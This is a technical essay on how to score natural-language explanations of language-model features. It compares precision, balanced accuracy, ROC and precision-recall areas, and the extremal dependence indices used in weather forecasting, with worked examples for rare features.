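Scorers also make careless mistakes. If a scorer wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of unrelated passages regardless of the explanation, its false-alarm rate is at least 0.01. With p = 0.001, even a perfect explanation would then have a measured precision of at most about 9%. Scoring more windows would make this estimate more exact, but wouldn't show whether the explanation or the scorer caused the errors.

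Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI observed in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that simulation scores depend disproportionately on recall. For example, an over-broad explanation of their "stop" feature scores highly. They expected this problem to get worse as dictionaries grew and features became sparser and more specific. But they found precision "extremely expensive to evaluate" when GPT-4 has to simulate every token, so they used an improved version of Neuron to Graph instead of English explanations for this purpose.

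Neuron to Graph builds an explanation from short token patterns. It takes a passage on which the feature fires and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces the tokens in this ending with padding, one at a time. If the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. The method builds the patterns from up to 16 firings and measures recall on another 16. Matching patterns against text takes almost no compute, so precision is easy to measure, and there is no scorer that could misapply the patterns.

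Gao and colleagues illustrated the range with one feature whose patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another whose patterns had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Compared with patterns for an older dictionary design that keeps every positive activation, patterns for dictionaries that keep only the k largest had more than 1.5 times the recall and slightly lower precision. Low scores are hard to interpret because no list of token patterns can capture a feature that follows meaning instead of wording.

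High figures can also mislead. One of their dictionaries had 2,048 features with 512 active on each token, and its features were easy to explain on average because many of them fired often. Always predicting a firing gives H = F = 1, so the formula gives a precision of p, which averages 25% in that dictionary. For a feature with p = 0.001, a precision of 25% would be impressive, because always predicting a firing would give only 0.1%.

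### Texts written to match the explanation

A year earlier, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had found a way to look for false alarms without reading through random text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, they audited GPT-4's explanations of some 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. About 1,700 of these had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and they drew 300 at random from that group.

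For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each in a sentence. A phrase counted as a false alarm if the neuron did not fire on it. To find misses, the researchers searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron did fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fitted the explanation. Mean precision was 0.64, mean recall 0.50 and mean F1 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. Among the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, though a weak correlation is to be expected because their simulation scores all lie between 0.8 and 1.

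They also showed why such explanations could score so well. The original test used ten passages, five with the strongest firings and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If a share s of passages contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − (1 − s)⁵, or about 5s when s is small. If s is one in a thousand, the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time, even though half of what the explanation names is wrong. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) likewise attribute the gap between the two scores to the heavy sampling of strong firings, which makes a correlation behave more like recall.

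The precision of 0.64 is still not the precision in natural text, because the 20 phrases counted equally however often people write them. An explanation that is right about 19 rare phrases and wrong about one common word would have a precision of 0.95 on the list but a very low precision on web text.

### Sampling where false alarms are likely

It is possible to look where false alarms are likely and still estimate how often they occur in natural text. The tester divides the silent windows into groups, samples each group at whatever rate is convenient, and weights the results by the groups' natural shares:

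F = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

Here wᵢ is the share of all silent text that belongs to group i, and Fᵢ is the false-alarm rate within that group. The shares must come from a method fast enough to run on a large corpus, such as a keyword search.

Suppose such a search marks 2% of silent windows as related to the feature's subject. With A, the scorer raises false alarms on 1% of the related windows and none of the others. With B, it raises them on 90% of the related windows and 0.2% of the others. Weighted by group size, the false alarm rates are 0.0002 for A and 0.02 for B, the same as before. In a sample of 500 related and 500 unrelated windows, the scorer should raise five false alarms with A, all on related windows, and the standard error of A's F is about 0.00009. Purely random sampling would need about 25,000 windows to match that standard error.

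The tester can sample fewer windows only if the search is reliable. Even with no false alarms in 500 unrelated windows, the false-alarm rate there could still be 0.6%, and since this group makes up 98% of silent text, A's precision could be as low as 9%. To rule that out, the tester must either sample many more unrelated windows or have another reason to trust the search. There is a good reason when the explanation is "the word *stop*", because no competent scorer would apply it to a passage without that word, but there is no comparable reason for an explanation such as "a tone of regret".

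Importance sampling extends the idea by giving each item its own chance of selection and then weighting it by the inverse of that chance. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, applied it to neurons in image models, with people as the scorers. Most concepts are rare, so a small uniform sample may contain no examples. They therefore favoured images on which the neuron was strongly active and on which SigLIP, an image-and-text model that takes little compute, detected the concept. This took about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to estimate the correlation between neuron and concept equally well. Sampling by the neuron's activation alone also helped, but less. It would be a poor choice for measuring precision, because false alarms are the cases where the activation is low and the concept is present.

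Their raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. At that error rate, only about 6% of "present" labels are correct for a concept in 1% of images, because false positives far outnumber true positives. Combining several ratings of each image by Bayes' theorem, with a low prior for rare concepts, cut the number of ratings needed by roughly another factor of five.

### Near misses

To make a test stricter, testers often add "hard negatives", passages that resemble the ones on which the feature fires but on which it stays silent. There are several ways to choose them, and the choice affects which mistakes the test reveals. *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation of EleutherAI's delphi software, describes an option that turns passages into vectors and picks silent ones close in meaning to those on which the feature fires. For the "stop" feature, this might find "carry on" and "keep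 going". A tester using an explanation that covers every "stop" would correctly reject both, so the test would not reveal that the explanation is too broad.

Another difficulty with using passages on which a similar feature fires is that similar features often fire together, and EleutherAI acknowledged that its version did not fully account for this. EleutherAI also asked a model to write ten passages that fitted each explanation and found that for many explanations the feature did not fire on them. This approach directly tests text that the explanation covers, but a model told only "the word *stop*" may happen to write "don't stop" every time.

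Whatever the method, the false-alarm rate on hard negatives covers only one small group of silent text. In the example above, it is 0.9 for B and 0.01 for A, a far clearer contrast than 50 random windows give. But pooling these passages with random ones can make precision estimates far too low. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* pools them when it computes one balanced accuracy from ten of each. If the ten hard passages came from the related group and the other ten from the unrelated group, B's pooled false-alarm rate would be 0.45. With p = 0.001, the formula then gives a precision of 0.2%, about 20 times too low. The same calculation gives 11% for A, whose true precision is 75%.

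The mix of pooled windows also affects which explanation scores higher. With equal numbers of related and unrelated windows, balanced accuracy is 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B, so A, the narrow explanation, is now ahead. A wins only when more than 39% of the silent windows are related. Nothing about the feature makes one mix more correct than another, unless the tester uses the natural share of 2%, where B wins easily. It is better to report results for hard and random passages separately and to state how common the hard ones are.

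### The case for ignoring the base rate

In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, a 2011 paper on forecasts of rare events, Ferro and Stephenson call a measure "base-rate independent" if it can be written as a function of the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F alone, so that it does not change with the mix of events. The Peirce score, balanced accuracy and the odds ratio meet this definition, while precision, frequency bias, F1 and the Heidke score do not. The idea goes back at least to 1912, when the statistician Udny Yule was recommending measures "unaffected by selection".

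They argue that a forecaster does not control how often events occur, so the number of events should not affect how the forecaster's skill is judged. They treat the two columns of the table as separate samples, one of events and one of non-events. Collecting more events changes the counts in the first column but not, on average, the proportions of hits and misses. They compare this to a medical test, whose chance of detecting a disease in someone who has it does not depend on how common the disease is.

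In their numerical example, a system forecasts 55 of 100 events and raises 45 false alarms in 900 non-events. A second period has 300 events and 700 non-events. The system is unchanged, so its hit rate H remains 0.55 and its false alarm rate F remains 0.05, which gives 165 hits and 35 false alarms. Its precision rises from 0.55 to 0.83 even though the forecasts have not improved.

This is a strong argument for the scores that interpretability researchers already use. The tester decides how many firings to include, so a score that depends on that number partly measures the tester's decision. Balanced accuracy on 50 firing and 50 silent passages estimates the same quantity as balanced accuracy on a million windows of natural text provided that, as Ferro and Stephenson require, the sampled events represent all events and the sampled non-events represent all non-events. Hard negatives don't represent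 all silent passages, and SAEBench oversamples strong firings, so its firing passages don't represent all firings.

### What base-rate independence costs

The drawback follows from the formula that Stephenson and colleagues gave for F. Take an explanation that covers every firing and, in total, k times as much text as it should. Its frequency bias is k, so the formula gives

H = 1 and F = (k − 1)p / (1 − p)

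Precision is 1/k at every base rate. But F shrinks in proportion to p, so for a rare enough feature the pair (H, F) comes as close as one likes to (1, 0), the values for a perfect forecast. Any score that depends only on H and F, and is continuous at that point, must then approach its perfect mark. Here are the figures for k = 20:

| Base rate | F | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
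| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.904 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.990 | 0.05 |
| 0.00002 | 0.0004 | 0.9998 | 0.05 |

The result holds for every weighting of recall against false alarms that is fixed in advance, and for the harmonic mean that Wang and colleagues use. Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed the case k = 2 on simulated and real units. As firing became rarer, balanced accuracy stopped distinguishing a correct description from one twice as broad. A score can avoid this problem only if it is discontinuous at the perfect point (H = 1, F = 0). The odds ratio is discontinuous there, but it doesn't help, because when H = 1 it is infinite however many false alarms there are. A score based on the logarithm of F is a better candidate, because the logarithm keeps changing as F approaches zero.

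Ferro and Stephenson's premise also fits explanations less well than forecasts. The writer of an explanation does not control how often the feature fires, but does decide how much text the explanation describes. You need to know p to judge whether that amount is right.

The false-alarm rate, F, can also change between corpora while precision stays the same. If a second corpus uses "stop" twice as often in every context, including after "don't" and "won't", the explanation "the word *stop*" is equally over-broad there. Its precision is unchanged, but its false-alarm rate roughly doubles. Ferro and Stephenson could fairly reply that F ought to change, because the silent passages now come from a different population. Which measure is steadier therefore depends on how the corpora differ. Precision is steadier when the feature and its near misses become more common together, as in this example,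 but H and F are steadier when only the proportion of firing to silent text changes.

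## Scores built for vanishingly rare events

Between 2008 and 2011, meteorologists proposed four scores built on logarithms, two of which use the logarithm of the false-alarm rate, F. They wanted to compare forecasts of increasingly extreme weather, not to penalize over-broad forecasts. As the weather being forecast becomes more extreme, the usual scores all approach the same value regardless of forecast quality.

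### How ordinary scores degenerate

Stephenson and colleagues used 6,266 measurements of six-hour rainfall at the Eskdalemuir observatory in Scotland from 1998 to 2003, along with the UK Met Office's forecasts for the same periods. Choosing a threshold turns a forecast in millimetres into a yes/no forecast. At 5 mm, about one period in ten counts as an event, and at 20 mm hardly any do. Ferro and Stephenson used the same data to show that recall and the false-alarm rate both fall towards zero as the threshold rises, while the odds ratio grows without limit.

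A score that doesn't depend on the base rate can still go to a trivial value as the definition of the event becomes stricter. Ferro and Stephenson call such a score "degenerate". Recall is independent of the base rate, but it can degenerate because a higher threshold replaces the events with more extreme ones, which are harder to forecast.

### The rate at which hits disappear

Suppose a forecaster says "yes" at random, as often as events occur. Both the forecasts and the events then have frequency p, so hits make up p² of all cases and recall is p. If the event becomes ten times rarer, recall falls to a tenth. Useful forecasts lose recall more slowly, roughly as

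H = κp^δ

where κ is a constant and δ lies between 0 and 1. The *extreme dependency score* (EDS), which Stephenson and colleagues adapted from the statistics of extreme values, recovers the exponent:

EDS = (log p − log H) / (log p + log H)

If κ is 1, then log H is δ log p, so log p cancels and EDS is (1 − δ) / (1 + δ). EDS equals 1 if recall doesn't fall as events get rarer, 0 if it falls as fast as a random forecaster's, and less than 0 if it falls faster. All four scores estimate this same rate of decline.

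At Eskdalemuir, EDS settled near 0.65 for the Met Office and near 0.35 for "persistence" forecasts, which simply assume that the next six hours will be as wet as the last. The exponents are 0.21 and 0.48. Each time the event becomes ten times rarer, the Met Office's recall therefore falls by a factor of 1.6, and that of persistence by a factor of 3. The table below shows what an exponent of 0.21 does to several scores if κ is 1 and forecasts are as many as events. (EDI is the successor to EDS described below.)

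| Base rate | Recall | Critical success index | Odds ratio | EDS | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 36 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 97 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 399 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 0.00001 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 10,700 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The forecasts would appear to get worse by the critical success index but better by the odds ratio.

The effect of the constant κ on EDS fades slowly as events become rarer, because κ enters through a logarithm. With κ = 0.5, EDS at a base rate of 0.001 would be 0.53, well below its limit of 0.65. Ferro and Stephenson acknowledge that the constant may matter too, and that their scores provide little information about it.

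### From EDS to SEDI

EDS takes no account of false alarms, so a forecaster can get a perfect score by always saying "yes". In 2009 Robin Hogan and two co-authors replaced the p in the numerator with q, the share of cases in which the forecast is "yes". This gives the *symmetric extreme dependency score*:

SEDS = (log q − log H) / (log p + log H)

It is symmetric because exchanging the misses and the false alarms leaves it unchanged. It still depends on the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson therefore replaced p with F throughout, which gives the *extremal dependence index*:

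EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H)

The replacement works because F = p(1 − H) / (1 − p) when forecasts are as many as events. As events get rarer and recall falls, this approaches p, so EDI has the same limit as EDS. Their *symmetric extremal dependence index* adds two terms:

SEDI = [log F − log H − log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)] / [log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)]

The extra terms hardly matter for very rare events, but they make the score the same no matter which of the two outcomes counts as the event. The numerator is now the negative log of the odds ratio, so SEDI is a log odds ratio scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

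Ferro and Stephenson calculate all four scores for a hypothetical system whose base rate rises from 0.1 in the first period to 0.3 in the second. They also calculate them for a version of the second period in which the system is adjusted so that it again forecasts as many events as occur.

| | Base rate | H | F | Frequency bias | EDS | SEDS | EDI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
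| Second period, same system | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Second period, altered system | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

EDS drops from 0.59 to 0.34 although the system forecasts exactly as before, while EDI stays at 0.67. In the last row, EDI is 0.63, even though the underlying forecasts are the same if the only change was a lower threshold for forecasting "yes". EDI does not change with the base rate as long as H and F stay fixed, but keeping forecasts as frequent as events requires moving the threshold when the base rate changes, which changes H and F and can therefore change EDI.

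Their comparison of properties, with the Gilbert score alongside, comes out as follows:

| Property | Gilbert | EDS | SEDS | EDI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative limit for rare events | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Base-rate independent | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Not maximized by a trivial rule such as "always yes" | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Regular | no | no | no | yes | yes |
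| Range always −1 to 1 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Same score for all random forecasts in large samples | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Zero separates better from worse than random | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Unchanged if event and non-event swap names | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Unchanged if misses and false alarms swap | yes | no | yes | no | no |

A score is "regular" if the pairs (F, H) that receive the same score form a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), as the results of a real forecasting system do when its decision threshold moves. Ferro and Stephenson see no general reason to want the two symmetries in the last rows. EDI and SEDI have all the other properties, subject to a condition.

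### As many forecasts as events

Ferro and Stephenson recommend calculating any of the four scores only for frequency-matched forecasts, after adjusting the decision threshold until the system forecasts as many events as occur. They report the frequency bias of the raw forecasts separately. Without matching, a score's limit as events get rarer depends on how the bias changes, so the score doesn't separate that change from how well the forecasts follow the events.

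No published study appears to have applied these indices to explanations of features, so the figures here come from the formulas alone. Explanations A and B, from the earlier worked example, have frequency biases of 0.8 and 20.9, so neither is frequency-matched. Putting their recall and false-alarm rates straight into the formulas gives

| | A (narrow) | B (broad) |
|---|---|---|
| EDS | 0.86 | 0.99 |
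| SEDS | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| EDI | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| SEDI | 0.90 | 0.98 |

EDI ranks B first, even though only one in 22 of its predicted firings is real. Taking the logarithm of F doesn't make EDI expose over-broad explanations, because the score compares log H with log F. B's recall is so close to 1 that log H is almost zero, and EDI stays high for almost any F. B's false alarms would have to rise from 19,980 to about 425,000 before its EDI fell to A's. The figure for the Peirce score was 350,000, so EDI is even more lenient on these two explanations. If the scorer misses nothing, log H is exactly zero and EDI is 1 for any number of false alarms.

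SEDS is the exception, because q directly measures the predicted firings. It ranks A above B, but it depends on the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson would not accept it here either, since unmatched SEDS has no dependable limit, but for a single feature with a known base rate it does rank A and B correctly.

Matching reverses the order of A and B if the scorer cannot tell which of B's 20,930 predicted firings are the likeliest. The tester then keeps 1,000 of them at random, of which about 45 will be real. Recall and precision are both 0.045, and B's EDI falls from 0.97 to 0.38. A has 200 predictions too few, and adding 200 at random lowers its EDI only from 0.89 to 0.88. A scorer with any ability to rank the windows would do better than random selection, but B's best 1,000 windows would have to contain around 600 real firings to equal A's EDI.

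Matching also removes much of the disagreement between the older scores. When there are as many predicted firings as real ones, false alarms equal misses, so precision, recall and F1 are the same number. Stephenson and colleagues add that the Heidke and Peirce scores coincide. All of these scores, and EDI, then rank explanations of one feature in the same order. EDI therefore adds nothing to recall in such a comparison, and its scale is harder to interpret. For example, with p = 0.001, an explanation whose precision and recall are both 0.1 has an EDI of 0.51. EDI may instead be useful for tracking one feature as the definition of firing gets stricter.

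For matched forecasts, Ferro and Stephenson estimate the standard error of EDI (with natural logarithms) as

s = 2 |log F + (H / (1 − H)) log H| / [H (log F + log H)²] × √(H(1 − H) / (pn))

The product pn is the number of events, so the standard error depends on how many firings the test contains. For an explanation with a matched recall of 0.6 and p = 0.001, the standard error is 0.006 with 1,000 firings, 0.03 with 50 and 0.06 with ten. The formula treats the base rate and the matching as exact, which makes small tests look more precise than they are.

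Small tests have a worse problem with empty cells. SEDI is undefined if any of the four counts is zero, and EDI is undefined if there are no false alarms. With 50 random silent windows, A raises no false alarms 99% of the time. A tester could still compute an EDI for A, though not a very informative one, by putting half a false alarm in the empty cell, which gives 0.80, or by replacing F with a tiny constant such as 10⁻¹², which gives 0.96.

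### What the scorer has to supply

Stephenson and colleagues matched a rainfall forecast by replacing each amount with its rank. If 10% of the observed totals count as events, so do the wettest 10% of the forecasts. In *Verification of extreme weather events*, Magnusson, Haiden and Richardson (2014) do the equivalent for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) by shifting the forecast threshold, separately for each three-month period, until misses equal false alarms.

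A scorer that attaches a probability to each window can go through the same procedure. The tester sorts the windows by probability and counts the top ones as predicted firings, as many as there are real firings: 1,000 in a million for the feature in the example. The probabilities do not have to be calibrated, since only their order matters. They do have to be fine-grained. If the scorer gives 5,000 windows the same 0.95, the tester can only choose among them at random. (Rainfall has this trouble as well. Observers recorded it to the nearest millimetre, and EDS at Eskdalemuir jumps about at low thresholds as a result.)

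On a balanced test set, the numbers of predicted and real firings in the set itself are the wrong ones to match. The tester wants equality in natural text, which means finding the threshold where

F(1 − p) = (1 − H)p

With a recall of 0.6 and p = 0.001, F must be 0.0004, or one false alarm in 2,500 silent windows. A test with 50 or 100 random silent windows is too small to locate the threshold that gives this rate, so matching requires the same large or carefully weighted samples as measuring precision.

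A yes/no scorer cannot be matched because it has no threshold to move. The scorer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for example, returns only 0 or 1 for each passage, which yields one pair of H and F. Switching answers at random, as above, changes the number of yes answers but adds no information about which to keep. Asking the model for a rating would solve this, as would reading the probability it assigns to "yes".

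Matching may also be the wrong goal. Magnusson and colleagues say that results after matching describe "potential rather than actual skill". Stephenson and colleagues mention tornado warnings, which forecast far more tornadoes than occur and which users have to take at face value. People who read a feature's label have to do the same, since they don't see the scorer's ranking. If the label covers twenty times too much text, a good ranking doesn't help them. The raw frequency bias therefore belongs next to any matched score.

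### Use in weather forecasting

The indices have been in routine use for over a decade. *Appendix C Verification Measures*, in the manual for the METplus forecast-verification tools, lists all four as standard output and advises showing EDS together with frequency bias. The *Plot selection User Interface* from COSMO, a weather-model consortium, offers EDI and SEDI.

Magnusson and colleagues used SEDI to track the skill of ECMWF's forecasts for Europe from 2002 to 2013. Skill at forecasting events that occur one day in fifty improved faster than skill at forecasting median conditions, most clearly for temperature a week ahead. For four-day forecasts, SEDI generally fell as events became more extreme, and it fell faster beyond the 95th percentile instead of levelling off toward a limit, as one might hope. They interpreted this decline as a real loss of skill. Their main results stop at the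 98th percentile because too few cases remained beyond it. That percentile corresponds to a base rate of 0.02, twenty times that of the feature in the example.

Recent papers differ in how they treat the matching condition. Erlandsen (2026), in *Seasonal Forecast Prediction of Upper Ocean Heat Content Extremes*, defines an ocean heatwave as the top 10% of values, with separate limits for the forecasts and the reference data, so heatwaves are about equally frequent in both. The system caught 33% of heatwaves in November and 27% in January, compared with about 10% for random forecasts. *PARDIG* (2026), on satellite estimates of rainfall, plots both SEDI and frequency bias at fixed rain rates. The bias plot is needed because the frequency bias of the comparison weather models drops towards zero above 5 mm an hour. *Joint Forecasting of Extreme Events through Dual-Stage Cascade Reservoir Computing*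 (2026) instead picks the decision threshold that maximizes SEDI. This is a reasonable way to tune a detector, but the result is no longer the quantity that Ferro and Stephenson defined.

*TailWeather* (2026) gives a good reason to score extremes separately. A correction trained to give more weight to extreme conditions reduced the error of week-ahead wind forecasts by 30–55%, but SEDI got worse for every hazard, lead time and test year, by as much as 0.45 for extreme wind one day ahead. Like that forecast error, simulation scores for explanations are averages, taken over all the text, so they could also improve while the scorer gets worse at picking out the strongest firings.

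The most direct recent assessment comes from the Croatian weather service. In *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026) tested conventional and rare-event scores on theoretical tables and on forecasts of strong and weak winds from two similar model configurations. As they expected, many of the usual scores depended on the base rate. They were surprised that EDI gave a consistent assessment of frequent events as well as rare ones. They add that it keeps some of the known limitations of yes/no scores. Their conference abstract gives no figures, so it supports wider use of EDI in general terms but is not evidence about forecasts as biased as explanation B.

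Published values also need checking against their formulas. The SEDS formula in the METplus manual has an extra factor of 2, which would give a perfect forecast a score of 3. *Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI* (2025) uses the name SEDI for a form of recall that contains no logarithms, the share of extreme water levels that the forecast also placed among the extremes.

### Raising the threshold on a feature's activation

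Like rainfall, a feature's activation is zero most of the time and occasionally large, so a tester could repeat the Eskdalemuir analysis on it. The tester would first run the feature over natural text and record its highest activation in each window, along with the scorer's rating of that window. Counting every activation above zero as a firing gives the feature's ordinary base rate, say 0.001. The tester would then raise the threshold so that only the strongest 300 firings per million windows count, then 100, then 30. At each threshold, the tester would predict firings in as many of the highest-rated windows as there are firings, then calculate recall and EDI. The slope of log H plotted against log p is the exponent δ.

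Legrand, Naveau and Oesting (2021), in *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes*, require the predictions in such a sequence to be nested, so a forecaster who predicts a category 5 hurricane cannot also predict that there will be no category 4. Taking the highest-rated windows from a single ranking guarantees this, while asking the scorer a new question at each threshold can produce predictions that are not nested.

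The tester would have to check whether the ratings are related to how strongly the feature fires, because detection tests only whether it fires. Suppose a scorer identifies all 1,000 firing windows in a million but rates them in random order. At the ordinary threshold it is perfect. When only the strongest 100 count, its 100 highest-rated windows contain about ten of them, so recall is 0.1 and EDI is 0.60. When only the strongest ten count, recall is 0.01 and EDI is 0.43. EDI keeps falling toward zero as the threshold rises, so in the limit the index would rate a faultless account of when the feature fires as no better than guessing. Simulation suits this analysis better than detection because the scorer predicts an amount.

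It is just as uncertain whether recall would fall at all. Stephenson and colleagues say that nobody has documented a weather forecasting system whose recall levels off above zero as events become rarer, although this is mathematically possible. Recall for features might well level off. Explanations are often based on only the strongest firings, and EleutherAI found that weak firings are less related to a feature's main pattern, so a scorer that predicts strength might do as well on the top 1% of firings as on the rest. If matched recall levelled off at 0.6, the critical success index would settle at 0.43, which is still informative. EDI would then be the degenerate score, because it would go to 1 for any explanation whose recall levelled off above zero.

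The theory offers limited guidance on this choice. Legrand and colleagues say that Ferro and Stephenson did not fully develop the convergence of their estimators or the link to the theory of extremes. They prefer an error rate based on the critical success index, calculated only over cases where both the forecast and the outcome exceed a lower threshold. On river levels in the Danube basin, they found that the choice of measure can change which classifier ranks highest.

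Data would run short quickly. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a raised-hemidiaphragm feature whose explanation has a detection F1 of 0.97. The feature fires on 159 of 500,000 samples, so the strongest tenth of its firings amounts to 16. Running more text would add firings, but scoring that text costs money. A first study could use features that fire on a few percent of windows, where making the event a hundred times rarer still leaves hundreds of firings in a million windows. A limiting EDI would be meaningful for an explanation only if the study found straight lines on the log-log plot and similar slopes for different scorers and different text.

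## ROC curves, precision-recall curves and scores for stated probabilities

If a scorer gives each passage a grade instead of a yes or no, we can compute recall and the false-alarm rate at every threshold for counting a grade as a "yes". Paulo and colleagues suggest that detection and fuzzing could use the probability the model assigns to its answer as a measure of certainty. They also tried two methods that produce grades directly, and scored both by the area under a ROC curve. In embedding scoring, a small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the grade is their similarity. In surprisal scoring, the grade is how much higher a probability a language model assigns to the passage when it is given the explanation than when it is given "Various unrelated sentences".

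### The ROC curve and its area

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. Suppose three firing and five silent windows, ordered from the highest rating to the lowest, are

firing, silent, firing, firing, silent, silent, silent, silent

The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that no window counts as a predicted firing. As the threshold drops, each firing window moves the curve up by a third, and each silent window moves it right by a fifth. The area under the curve has five equally wide columns, one for each silent window, and a column's height is the share of firing windows rated above that silent window. The first column is 1/3 high and the other four are 1 high, so the area is 13/15, or 0.87. The ROC area is therefore the chance that a random firing window has a higher rating than a random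 silent one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The ROC curve for a yes/no scorer has a single corner, at (F, H), and the area under it is (1 + H − F) / 2, which is balanced accuracy. So explanations A and B from the worked example have ROC areas of 0.80 and 0.965.

For rare features, most of the area under a ROC curve comes from false positive rates at which precision is very low. With p = 0.001, even perfect recall gives a precision above 50% only when the false positive rate is below about 0.1%, and above 10% only when it is below about 0.9%. Once the false positive rate exceeds about 10%, precision is below 1%.

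A vague explanation C with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 would have an ROC area of 0.80, the same as A's. But in natural text, only 0.4% of the firings predicted with C would be real, compared with 75% of those predicted with A.

A scorer that gives graded ratings can also have a high area under the ROC curve but poor precision. The table below assumes that the ratings of firing and silent windows follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation.

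| ROC area | Precision and recall when frequency-matched, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 9.5% |
| 0.98 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 50% |

In Paulo and colleagues, the median area under the ROC curve was about 0.68 for embedding scores and 0.51 for random explanations. An area of 0.68 is clearly better than chance, but under the table's assumptions fewer than one in a hundred of the top-rated windows would be real firings. Real ratings may not be normally distributed, and a scorer with a few very reliable high ratings would do much better than the table suggests.

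### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. Testers usually summarize it by *average precision*, the mean of the precisions at each firing window. In the eight-window example these are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so average precision is 0.81. A random ranking has an average precision of about p, the base rate, which is therefore the no-skill level. A perfect ranking still scores 1 however rare the event, as *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) points out.

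| | A (narrow) | B (broad) | C (vague) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.80 | 0.965 | 0.80 |
| Average precision, p = 0.001 | 0.450 | 0.043 | 0.003 |
| Average precision, balanced test set | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

In natural text, average precision separates A from C and ranks A above B, but on a balanced test set it ranks B above A, as F1 did.

Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines overstates the area under it. If a scorer cannot rank the remaining windows, lowering the threshold enough to find a tenth of A's 400 missed firings also means accepting a tenth of the silent windows. Precision then drops from 0.75 to 0.006, whereas a straight line to the end of the curve would put it at 0.68. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the correct curved interpolation and note that some common tools lack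 it.

### Which curve to use when events are rare

Saito and Rehmsmeier made the best-known case for the precision-recall curve. In one of their examples, a classifier has a recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 on two sets of 20 items. Its precision is 0.6 on the set with ten positives and 0.33 on the set with five, but the ROC plot is the same for both. They argue that readers take a low false-alarm rate to mean few false alarms, which is wrong when there are many negatives. Many guides have adopted this view. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from a European medical-imaging society, warns that the ROC area can be "misleadingly high" when a disease is rare.

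Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC area is not inflated. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 items with one, nine or 99 negatives per positive, repeating each case 1,000 times. Median ROC areas stayed the same at every ratio, while precision-recall areas changed drastically. The same point on one ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. They also found that subtracting the no-skill level from a precision-recall area, or dividing by it, does not remove the effect of the base rate. For example, Explanation A's average precision is 0.45 above the no-skill level in natural text and 0.30 above it on a balanced set, or 450 times and 1.6 times that level.

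Richardson and colleagues recommend the ROC area up to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 for testers who care most about the highest ratings. That limit is far too loose for a feature with p = 0.001, where precision at that limit is at most 1%. Average recall over that range is 0.86 for B, 0.62 for A and 0.20 for C, so the measure separates A from C but still ranks B first. A overtakes B only if the tester sets the limit below about 0.027.

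McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the difference between the two areas into a pair of formulas:

ROC area = 1 − average of F(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of F(t) / q(t)

Both averages are over the ratings t of the firing windows. F(t) is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is t, and q(t) is the share of all windows rated above t. Dividing by q(t) gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking.

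The effect is large for rare features. In a million windows with 1,000 firings, swapping a silent window with a firing one ranked directly below it raises the ROC area by one billionth, wherever the pair is in the ranking. The same swap raises average precision by 0.0005 if the pair is in first and second place, but by only about two billionths if the pair is around place 20,000, with 950 firings found by then.

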